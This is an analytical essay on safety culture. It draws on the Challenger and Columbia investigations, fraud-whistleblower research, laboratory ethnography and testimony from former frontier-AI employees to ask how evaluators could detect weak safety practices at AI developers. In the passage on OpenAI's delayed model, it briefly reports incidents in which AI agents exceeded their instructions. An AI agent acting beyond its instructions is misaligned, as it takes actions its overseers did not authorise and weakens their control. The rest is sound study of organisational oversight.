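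Investigators who start from a disaster usually find warnings that people ignored, so it helps that Feynman also looked at parts that did not fail. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but he found that their standards had loosened in the same way. The original rule treated any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and by 1986 some officials counted a blade as failed only if it had broken through. He found no such loosening in the flight software. A separate team tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and everyone took any error found at that stage very seriously. Normalisation of deviance at NASA was therefore not an illusion of hindsight, but it was not universal either.

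### Engineers, managers, safety staff and Feynman

The engineers closest to the hardware were not consistently right about it. For years Thiokol's engineers reassured Marshall about the joint, while Marshall's own engineers, Ray above all, pressed for a new design. By 1985 some of the Thiokol engineers, who had handled the blackened rings, were frightened. Boisjoly wrote to Lund in July that a joint failure could cost lives. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the team assigned to the problem. By the night before the launch, the two organisations had swapped positions.

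Marshall's managers knew most of the same facts, but they had a theory of why the joint was safe and had defended it at one review after another. On the night before the launch, they judged Thiokol's new evidence by whether it overturned that theory.

NASA also employed safety staff, but no one thought to invite them to the telephone conference. The Rogers Commission found that the headquarters safety office had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. Marshall's equivalent office reported to the director who oversaw the hardware it was checking. Its head admitted that the worsening trend "just jumps off the page" once someone assembles the data, which his office had not done. An advisory panel that Congress had created to review NASA's safety had followed the shuttle since 1971, but there is no sign that it ever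 examined the joint.

Feynman, who had never worked on the shuttle, became the most famous outside observer when he dipped a piece of O-ring rubber in ice water at a public hearing and showed that it did not spring back. But insiders had led him to the answer. Before the inquiry's first meeting, he asked engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA centre in California, to brief him, and the second line of his notes recorded scorched O-rings. The hint about cold came from another member of the inquiry, the Air Force general Donald Kutyna. In an interview quoted in *Who Discovered Why The Challenger Exploded?*, Kutyna later said that the astronaut Sally Ride, who also sat on the Commission, had silently handed him a NASA document on how the rubber stiffened in the cold. She trusted him not to expose the NASA employees who had given it to her, since they could lose their jobs.

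Feynman mainly contributed freedom to speak. He noted that Kutyna had to consider the Air Force and Ride had to consider NASA, while he had no such ties. He was also willing to have lunch with the people who did the work. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, he learned that the workers who assembled the boosters had noticed many problems and had ideas for fixing them. NASA required them to report in writing, but many were not good at writing memos.

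Feynman also asked people to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. At Marshall, he asked three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. Lovingood first avoided giving a figure, then said 1 in 100,000 when pressed. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were much closer.

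The result resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, but it comes from only four people in one room, and engineers did not always agree with one another. Feynman reported that engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, put the risk at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300. Lovingood's absurd estimate also did not stop him from taking a warning seriously. On the eve of the launch, he understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay and urged his superior to alert Aldrich.

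### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Staff noticed the strike on the second day of the flight, when they reviewed the launch video. According to *Self evaluation tool*, a teaching document from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), no one could persuade the managers that the strike was a hazard, and NASA made no formal attempt to check the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

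NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam, but it had done so on many flights, and each safe landing made the damage look more like a repair job. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and doubted that foam could have caused the accident. "We were comfortable with it," he said, as quoted in Vaughan's comparison of the two accidents.

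The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers had turned them down. As in 1986, the engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures.

NASA had responded to Challenger by redesigning the joint and creating a new safety office at headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme, and that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA had fixed the fault in the booster but left most of the organisation as it was. Budget cuts and a tight schedule then put it under the same kind of strain as before. The board expected NASA's staff to resist its recommendations too.

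Vaughan testified to this inquiry's investigators, who then recruited her, and she helped write their chapter comparing the Columbia and Challenger accidents. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the board's findings resembled hers on Challenger. Because she worked on the inquiry, that agreement does not independently confirm her theory. It is better evidence that she published the theory seven years before the Columbia accident.

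### Which step failed

People at NASA and Thiokol saw the O-ring problem early and recorded it well, but seeing the problem was the only one of the four steps of detection that worked.

The Rogers Commission put most weight on how problems were reported. It thought the launch would have been highly unlikely if the people who made the final decision had known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have waited for warmer weather. Ebeling had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. When asked whether he had told anyone, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

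Better reporting might not have been enough, though. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion. They called the lack of a good backup seal "most critical" but also advised that it was safe to keep flying. The investigators judged that this briefing alone should have halted flights until NASA had fixed the joint, but the officials who heard it did not recognise what it meant and let flights continue. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly and Thompson recognised the danger and told their own managers, who did not act on it. Different people failed to recognise the danger or act on it at different steps, so fixing any one step might not have saved Challenger.

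Critics often complain that Vaughan's account excuses individuals, because if everyone was following the rules of a culture, it can seem that nobody did anything wrong. The Rogers Commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Psych Safety explains that Vaughan rejected the theory of an amoral calculation, in which managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. She replies to her critics that explaining a decision does not excuse it, and that replacing people does little good if their successors inherit the same pressures and habits. The Columbia disaster supports her argument, since the same pattern returned under different managers 17 years after Challenger.

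Her reply is more convincing about the years in which NASA gradually came to accept the danger than about the night before the launch. By then several engineers had objected plainly, and Mulloy, who was already on the telephone to Aldrich, could have passed on the objection in one more sentence.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are not too new for the lessons of older disasters to apply. They describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner by citing its record in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. A frontier developer makes a similar argument if it treats the safe release of one model as evidence that a more capable one is safe. David Robinson's criticism of trial and error at OpenAI is about the same habit.

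They also recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who find fault with everything. NASA already had such people. Ray objected for years, and his superiors eventually accepted that he was right about the backup ring, but the shuttle kept flying with it. A company that hires critics has to decide in advance what they will have the authority to stop.

Deviance is harder to spot at an AI company. The shuttle's designers had written down that gas should not reach the rings, so any scorching was plainly a departure from the design. AI developers often cannot say beforehand exactly how a new model should behave, so an odd result may not contradict anything they wrote down. NASA could also recover its boosters from the sea and measure the damage, whereas a model that misbehaves may leave no trace that anyone thinks to check. But the shuttle had flown only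 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and a widely used AI model produces far more evidence of small failures in a single day than those flights did, if the company looks for it.

NASA was also a public agency. The Commission could question its staff under oath, and the records later went to the National Archives, where Vaughan could read them. No one has that kind of access to a private AI company. An evaluator who wants to detect such drift before an accident would need the old documents as well as the current ones, because the O-ring limits looked reasonable at each review and the problem was visible only across the sequence. For a frontier model, the evaluator could ask what test result would have stopped the release two versions ago, and whether the company has since released a model with that result.

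## What employees see, and what stops them from saying it

An evaluator can learn from a developer's documents which tests a model passed and when the company released it. It is harder to learn from them that the company moved the release date forward twice, or that an employee dropped an objection after her manager spoke to her privately. Staff learn these things in their ordinary work, by hearing what people say in the last meeting before a launch and noticing who gets promoted afterwards.

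Some of what employees see eventually becomes public. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an Atlantic article for which the magazine interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. By autumn 2023, OpenAI's board had discovered that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not been forthcoming with it about a range of issues, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which was set up to approve releases. If OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding this out, someone reading its launch reports could not have done so.

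Companies may be making more of their important decisions out of public view. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who joined OpenAI, expects them to make their most consequential choices before any public release, including how to use new models internally to speed up AI research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he says he could not think clearly about a frontier developer without being inside one. That conclusion suits a new employee, but an outsider who judges companies by their launches would miss a model that staff had been using for months.

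Employees can also report what a company lacks. David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and, according to Bot Mutiny, wrote that none of the colleagues he met there had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Safety reports don't list the kinds of people a company has never hired. But OpenAI may employ people with that experience on teams he never worked with.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

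Economists have counted who exposes corporate fraud, though nobody seems to have done the same for weaknesses in safety cultures. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items per case to find who first set the exposure in motion, which was not always the person the press later celebrated. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the company's whistleblower.

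In some of the cases, the company disclosed the fraud itself, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Someone else exposed the other 152. Employees exposed 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Journalists and industry-specific regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7 percent.

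Employees' 17 percent was the largest share, but it is small considering what they knew. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most cases the people who knew did not speak out. They had good reason to keep quiet. Of the whistleblowers whose names became known, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. James Bingham exposed fraud at Xerox, and his lawyer said that "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again".

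Cash rewards seem to have made employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in industries that bill the government, such as health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, against 14 percent in other industries. Three whistleblowers in the sample had already collected their rewards, two of $35 million and one of $70 million. The share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in health care than elsewhere, so the rewards don't seem to have led many people to make things up. Dyck and colleagues found no effect from the protection against retaliation that Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002, although they had only about two years of data after the change.

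Auditors also had inside access, and they also suffered for using it. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. But after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. The scandals themselves may explain part of the rise, but it still suggests that people with inside access find more problems when looking for them is clearly part of their job.

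More recent figures come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which surveys its members about cases they have investigated. The report covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, compared with 15 percent for internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases.

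That is more than the 17 percent in the older study, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the ACFE cases involve someone stealing from an employer, and an employee who reports the thief is helping the company. A tip can also be a report to a supervisor, which is where whistleblowers most often start. Dyck and colleagues studied companies that were themselves accused, and counted only people who made the matter public. An employee who thinks her company neglects safety is in the harder situation that Dyck and colleagues studied. Neither study can include frauds that nobody discovered.

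Even a precise and correct report may get nowhere. Michael Vines, a bookkeeper at the health care company HealthSouth, reportedly sent his concerns to its auditor, Ernst & Young, which ignored them. He then wrote on a Yahoo message board in early 2003 that the company's books contained invented assets. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) recounts that another user replied that anyone with real information would have bet against the shares and told the appropriate people.

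### Why a weak safety culture is harder to report

Vines knew that assets on a company's books have to exist. Fraud cases involve a rule, and usually a document that shows whether someone broke it. But suppose an AI company gives its testers four weeks with a new model, three weeks with the next one, and ten days with the one after that. No rule sets the right amount of time, and there are reasons for each cut, so an engineer who dislikes the trend cannot point to the cut that went too far.

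Because people who commit fraud hide it, the fraud figures are good evidence that employees have better access than outsiders. They are much weaker evidence that employees would recognise a gradual decline. Everyone on the testing team can see that the schedule has shrunk, but it is hard to recognise this as a problem, as it was for the engineers who accepted a little more damage to the shuttle's O-rings each year.

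A company can make its safety decisions easier to check by writing down in advance what it will do. Employees then have something definite to report if the company does otherwise, but the company can also change the commitment before breaking it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) lists several such changes at Anthropic. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, later planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to regard pushing the frontier forward as desirable. According to Zarkesh, it also dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

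Someone who joined the company at the last stage would have found a settled policy with arguments behind it. Such changes are not always a decline, since a company may learn that an early commitment was a mistake. A long-serving employee can at least say what reasons people gave at the time and whether anyone objected.

### What keeps employees quiet

Staff at frontier developers hold shares that have become very valuable. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. An employee who published a damaging account just before a listing could cost herself and her colleagues a great deal of money. Some Anthropic staff have pledged much of their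 equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive to stay silent, but donors usually want their charities to receive more money.

OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. After Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from them.

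The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies to abandon such agreements, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and protect staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

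Fear for their careers can keep employees quiet even when no contract does. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for talking may not find a comparable job elsewhere. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may have made others more careful. Employees can reduce the risk by speaking together. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 staff at frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. But a letter that staff at several rival companies can all sign is unlikely to describe specific events inside one of them.

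Loyalty restrains employees more gently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move from a grantmaker to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He mentioned that he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Still, a writer who knows that his employer will read the draft may leave some things out without being asked.

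Belief in the mission can affect what people think as well as what they say. Zarkesh describes how this works at Anthropic. If the company is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead also does good, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay ahead. Because this argument depends on the rivals being worse, it gives the company and its staff a reason to think badly of them. The incentive is also personal, because people who joined to do good, including Zarkesh, find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might be doing harm.

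Zarkesh was already questioning Anthropic's effect on the world before leaving, but only grasped "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" afterwards. Motivated reasoning means arguing one's way to the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. An anonymous hotline does not help with this, because people who have already excused a practice to themselves see nothing to report. An evaluator who asks whether staff feel free to speak would not detect it either, since staff could sincerely answer yes.

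### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

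SB 53 protects only a small group of employees. Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports, might have qualified, but Coxon, who researched how to train models, and Zarkesh, who worked on infrastructure, probably would not have. The act also does not protect a safety specialist who takes her story to a newspaper. A complaint that people are too rushed to think, or that managers wear down objectors, describes neither a specific danger nor a breach of the act.

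SB 53 may do more to help indirectly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so breaking their own written rules can break the law. California's general labour code already protects any employee who reports to a government agency or a superior something she reasonably believes is illegal. An engineer on any team should therefore have some protection if she reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

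SB 53 protects employees who report problems but does not reward them, and rewards seemed to be what worked in the fraud cases. Rewards for safety reports would be hard to design because the government usually has no stolen money to recover and share. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. An informant who received 30 percent, as the most successful fraud informants do, would get at most $300,000 per violation. Many researchers at these companies probably hold shares worth far more.

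### Coxon, Robinson and Zarkesh

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he could compare the two. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Zarkesh gave a similar description of Anthropic two months later.

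Two prominent Anthropic employees then endorsed parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

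In the posts that Nolan quotes, Hubinger and Marks agree with Coxon about the danger, the lack of a solution and the reasons for the race. Neither says that Anthropic hides test results, ignores its safety staff or breaks its own rules, so an outsider could believe everything in the posts and still not know whether the company is careful in its daily work.

Robinson's essay of October 2026 is more about daily habits. As Bot Mutiny quotes him, he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He wrote that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error cannot lead to disaster. He considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the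 company.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He listed other changes, including stronger security in its testing environments, better real-time monitoring and more work with outside evaluators. These measures may be useful, but they do not address Robinson's complaint that people are too rushed to think about larger changes. OpenAI's recent delay of its GPT-6.1 Astra model is better evidence in its favor. According to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, OpenAI delayed the model because it did not meet the company's safety standards, as 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported. This shows that OpenAI does not always put its schedule first, but the delay came after incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, when many people were watching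 the company.

Zarkesh's letter is the most generous toward a former employer. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh's main worry is how the company makes decisions, particularly "how high the bar seemed to be" for any that might let a competitor get ahead.

### How much the testimony is worth

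People who leave and publish are probably unhappier than the average employee, and they may have private grievances. In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 29 percent of those with an identified whistleblower were associated with a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. But the study excluded fraud cases that courts dismissed or that settled for little, so these whistleblowers were drawing attention to something serious even though they had a quarrel with their employer. Because of that exclusion, the study also cannot show how often aggrieved employees are wrong.

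Other motives can affect what former employees say. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said that the decision to speak was his alone. Zarkesh's explanation of bias also applies to people who have left, because someone who has given up a well-paid job strongly wants to believe that leaving was right. After hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic, Zarkesh was more convinced of the reservations that had led to leaving. That may be because of what Zarkesh learned in those conversations, or because people tend to feel surer of a choice after making it.

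People who stay, by contrast, have reasons to approve of the company, including their shares and their friendships. The posts by Hubinger and Marks carried weight because employees who criticise their company are speaking against their own interests. But at a company that publicly says AI is dangerous, an employee risks little by saying so too. It would have been riskier to say that a particular launch should not have happened.

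The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who works for neither company, called Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). His opinion is fairly close to Zarkesh's, but it offers only a modest check because writers like Mowshowitz learn about the company partly from public statements by its current and former staff.

It helps to separate statements about what happens at a company from forecasts and verdicts. Earlier in 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published a resignation letter that was full of concern but so vague that Gizmodo mocked it in *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*. Readers could tell that he was troubled, but an evaluator could not have checked much of the letter. The later statements contain more that an evaluator could check.

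| Statement | Kind | How an evaluator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson: staff were too busy to consider big changes | Description of working life | Look for proposed changes and see how many anyone had time to examine |
| Robinson: he never met a colleague with a background in aviation or nuclear safety | Fact about his own experience | Compare it with hiring records |
| Marks: the more senior the employee, the more concerned | Fact about opinions | Survey staff anonymously by rank |
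| Zarkesh: decisions that risked falling behind needed exceptional reasons | Description of decisions | Collect cases in which safety and speed conflicted, and see which won |
| Hubinger: more than a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | Forecast | Examine his reasons, since no company record can settle it |
| Coxon: neither company is acting responsibly | Verdict | Agree on a standard of responsibility first |

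Marks's statement conflicts with MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which managers who rely on other people's results have the fewest doubts. Both could be right, since senior staff may worry more about AI in general and less about their own company's safeguards. To check this, researchers would have to survey staff about each worry separately.

Hubinger's forecast deserves attention because he knows the technical work well, but it is not evidence about safety culture. A company could be scrupulous and still be building something nobody knows how to control. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible could still be right that her team has stopped reading its test results. An evaluator who dismisses a witness for sounding alarmist, or believes her because she sounds calm, may get the facts about the company wrong.

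### Should worried employees leave?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, published an appeal to AI company staff titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that researchers who leave take valuable skills away from the race and are freer to speak. Robinson's and Zarkesh's experiences partly support this. Robinson considered staying to fight for change but found that nobody had time for it, and Zarkesh needed distance from the company to see a bias there.

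Departures also remove witnesses, starting with the most worried. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it takes too many risks. If half of those 200 resign, the critics fall from 20 percent of the staff to 11 percent. A survey would then show a healthier safety climate, even though only the staff had changed. Embedded evaluators would also find fewer people willing to tell them where to look.

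Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. A person who resigned in August can describe how the company handled that summer's models, but by the following spring it may have replaced both the models and the managers who approved them. Former employees can still reliably describe lasting habits, such as how a team treats someone who objects, but they are much less useful for judging whether a safeguard works today.

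Zarkesh gave former colleagues the milder advice to get out of the company more and talk to people elsewhere in the industry (IT之家, *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, 2026). This might give them some of the distance that comes with leaving, without the loss of access. It would not suit everyone. Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while still working there, but saw the extent of the problem only after leaving.

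Whether it is better to stay or leave probably depends on whether anyone listens to the employee. An employee whose objections still change decisions, or who can speak to an evaluator in confidence, does more good by staying than one whose manager stopped replying a year ago. Coxon was free to accuse Anthropic because he was resigning. His account was harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding because Hubinger and Marks were still there to confirm parts of it.

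## What ethnographers learn by living inside laboratories

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes scenes from his time in a junior role at the company between October 2022 and May 2023. He wrote down very little at the time, so he gives only the gist of what people said. He favoured emotionally intense moments because he remembers them best and sharing them does not violate the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. An ethnographer in the same office would have taken notes every day, including the dull days, before knowing which remarks would matter.

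Ethnographers try to see what employees see without becoming employees themselves. They have done this among hormone researchers, bomb designers and aircraft carrier crews, but hardly ever at frontier AI companies.

### How the fieldwork is done

An ethnographer first needs access to the laboratory, which often depends on one well-placed person. The best-known laboratory ethnography, *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), began when Roger Guillemin, who ran a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, invited the French philosopher Bruno Latour, a fellow Burgundian. According to the book, Latour had been doing research in the Ivory Coast, where white teachers complained that boys at technical schools could not "see in three dimensions". He found that the schools taught engineering drawing before the boys had ever handled an engine. He wondered what would happen if someone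 studied first-rate scientists with the methods he had used there, and Guillemin agreed to let him try if he brought his own funding.

Latour spent 21 months in the laboratory, from October 1975 to August 1977. He had an office beside the benches, could join most discussions and read the archives, and worked part-time as a technician, though he was bad at it. Once he could not remember whether he had already put a dose into beaker 12, and a day's work was lost. He learned from the mistake how much unwritten skill the competent technicians used to produce a clean curve.

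The field notes are detailed. In one entry, timed to the second, a scientist shouts from his office to ask whether anyone has found a certain hormone in tumour cells. A colleague recalls a conference abstract that presented its presence there as a well-known fact. When the scientist asks for the evidence, the colleague is no longer sure that anyone tested it directly. An interviewer who came a month later would probably not have heard about this exchange.

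Ethnographers compare such notes with what people say and write elsewhere. Latour collected drafts, letters, memos and data sheets, and interviewed every member of the laboratory. The comparison matters because scientists often change their account when they talk to outsiders. Latour and Woolgar also noticed that scientists expect a sociologist to want scandal, so they talk about that and treat the technical work as none of the sociologist's business. An evaluator who asks AI researchers about safety culture might likewise hear a lot about quarrels between executives and very little about how the team decides that a test result is good enough.

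The ethnographer eventually leaves and writes for people who do not share the group's assumptions. Latour wrote the book with Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist who had not done the fieldwork. Latour had been open about his role, and he discussed early drafts with the people in them. He and Woolgar changed names and dates, and used only anecdotes that they thought unlikely to have social or political repercussions. That restriction was reasonable in a book about how scientists establish facts, but it would exclude much of the best evidence from a study of safety culture, since an account of how a manager wore down an objector is bound to have repercussions.

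### What scientists left out of their own accounts

Guillemin's group had worked out the structure of TRF, a hormone from the brain, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1977. Latour and Woolgar describe how a laboratory claim became a fact. At first, people named whoever had made the claim and suggested that it might be noise. If the objections stopped, people gradually dropped these qualifications, until the fact seemed "unconstructed by anyone".

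Whether the objections stopped depended partly on how hard it was to object. If a result came from a mass spectrometer, a critic would have had to dispute the physics built into the machine. But ten chemists would stand up to say that a result from thin-layer chromatography, a simpler technique, was not proof. Something similar could happen to a safety test at an AI company. A test that began as one engineer's rough idea may become the standard measure within a year, and anyone who doubts it then has to dispute every comparison between models that relied on it.

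Latour and Woolgar drew the larger philosophical conclusion that scientists construct reality in this process. Jonas Salk, who founded the institute, wrote in his introduction that he had doubts about this way of thinking and that many details of his own work did not fit it. A reader can share Salk's doubts and still accept the observations.

The scientists found the book unsurprising, if not trivial. The book itself said it was unlikely to tell working scientists anything new. They already knew how their daily work was done, but left it out of their papers. This suggests that fieldwork is good at recovering what people know but don't report, which may be most of what an evaluator needs. It doesn't show that an ethnographer can find dangers that nobody in the laboratory has noticed.

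Diana Forsythe, an American anthropologist, began observing AI laboratories in 1986 and continued at several of them for most of a decade. The researchers there built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis. She found that they treated knowledge as something an expert can state. They typically interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules, and seldom watched the specialist at work. The rules therefore left out whatever the specialist did without thinking or relied on colleagues to do. Forsythe argued that this omission helped explain why the systems failed so abruptly on cases slightly outside their rules.

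She noticed the same habit in how the researchers described themselves. When she asked about their work, they talked about writing programs and solving problems, but she saw them spend much of the day in meetings, on email and helping one another. They left these activities out because they did not count them as real work, not because they wanted to hide them. Their idea of knowledge excluded a doctor's unstated habits in much the same way. If she had relied on interviews alone, her account would have left out both.

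Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he trained as an anthropologist. For about two years in the late 1980s, he lived among the staff of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons. He could not enter the classified areas, so he got to know the scientists in the town, at its churches and in long interviews. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes people of varied politics who mostly agreed that the weapons existed to prevent war, and who felt at ease designing them.

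Gusterson thought the arguments for deterrence did not fully explain the designers' ease with nuclear weapons. He attributed much of it to nuclear tests, which he compared to initiation rites. A designer prepared a device for months, worried that it would fail, and then saw it explode more or less as predicted. After several tests, designers came to feel that they could control weapons that frightened outsiders.

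Weapons scientists had good reason to treat a successful test as evidence that the bomb worked, and there was nothing ritual about trusting it for that. But they also took reassurance from it that deterrence would hold, which no explosion could show. An AI researcher who has been through six anxious launches without a disaster may feel similarly reassured. If someone asked why she felt safe, she would probably give the company's arguments, because she would consider those her reasons.

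### Fieldwork on safety

In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, wanted to know why some organisations that did dangerous work had so few serious accidents. Over several years they made repeated short trips to sea on American aircraft carriers, including the Carl Vinson. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the researchers saw authority pass to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. A junior sailor could stop a landing if the deck was not clear. The researchers thought that even the constant turnover of crew helped, because everyone was always teaching or learning the job.

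In a well-known story from the Carl Vinson, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted airborne aircraft until the crew found the tool. The next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony. A questionnaire could have established that sailors felt free to report mistakes, but the story shows what a commander was prepared to give up when one of them did.

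The French sociologist Mathilde Bourrier observed maintenance shutdowns at two French and two American nuclear plants in the 1990s. At the French plants, crews quietly adapted procedures that did not fit the job, because getting them changed took too long. At Diablo Canyon in California, the people who wrote the procedures were on hand to revise them quickly, so crews could usually follow them. Bourrier's comparison suggests that the Californian crews had better support, which an auditor who counted violations might have mistaken for greater discipline. This is relevant to AI companies, where the work changes faster than almost any written rule.

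Critics of the carrier research, including the political scientist Scott Sagan, objected that the Berkeley group had chosen organisations with good records and then explained why they were good. Sagan went through declassified documents on American nuclear forces, which also seemed to have an excellent record, and found a series of close calls. Organisations that already believe they are safe may also be the most willing to admit researchers, so an AI company that welcomes an ethnographer is probably not typical.

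The sociologists Susan Silbey and Ruthanne Huising studied people who were much less enthusiastic about safety rules. For several years from the early 2000s, they followed a large American research university as it introduced a new system to manage chemical, biological and radiation hazards in its laboratories, after trouble with federal inspectors. The professors were formally responsible for their laboratories, but many left the daily work of compliance to students, technicians and administrators. Full compliance was impossible in practice because the rules had not been written for thousands of changing experiments.

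A small number of staff who knew how the laboratories ran kept practice tolerably close to the rules. They asked around to find out why someone had broken a rule, and worked out an arrangement that the scientists would accept. Silbey and Huising called this "relational regulation". These staff often had little formal authority, and an organisation chart would not have shown who they were.

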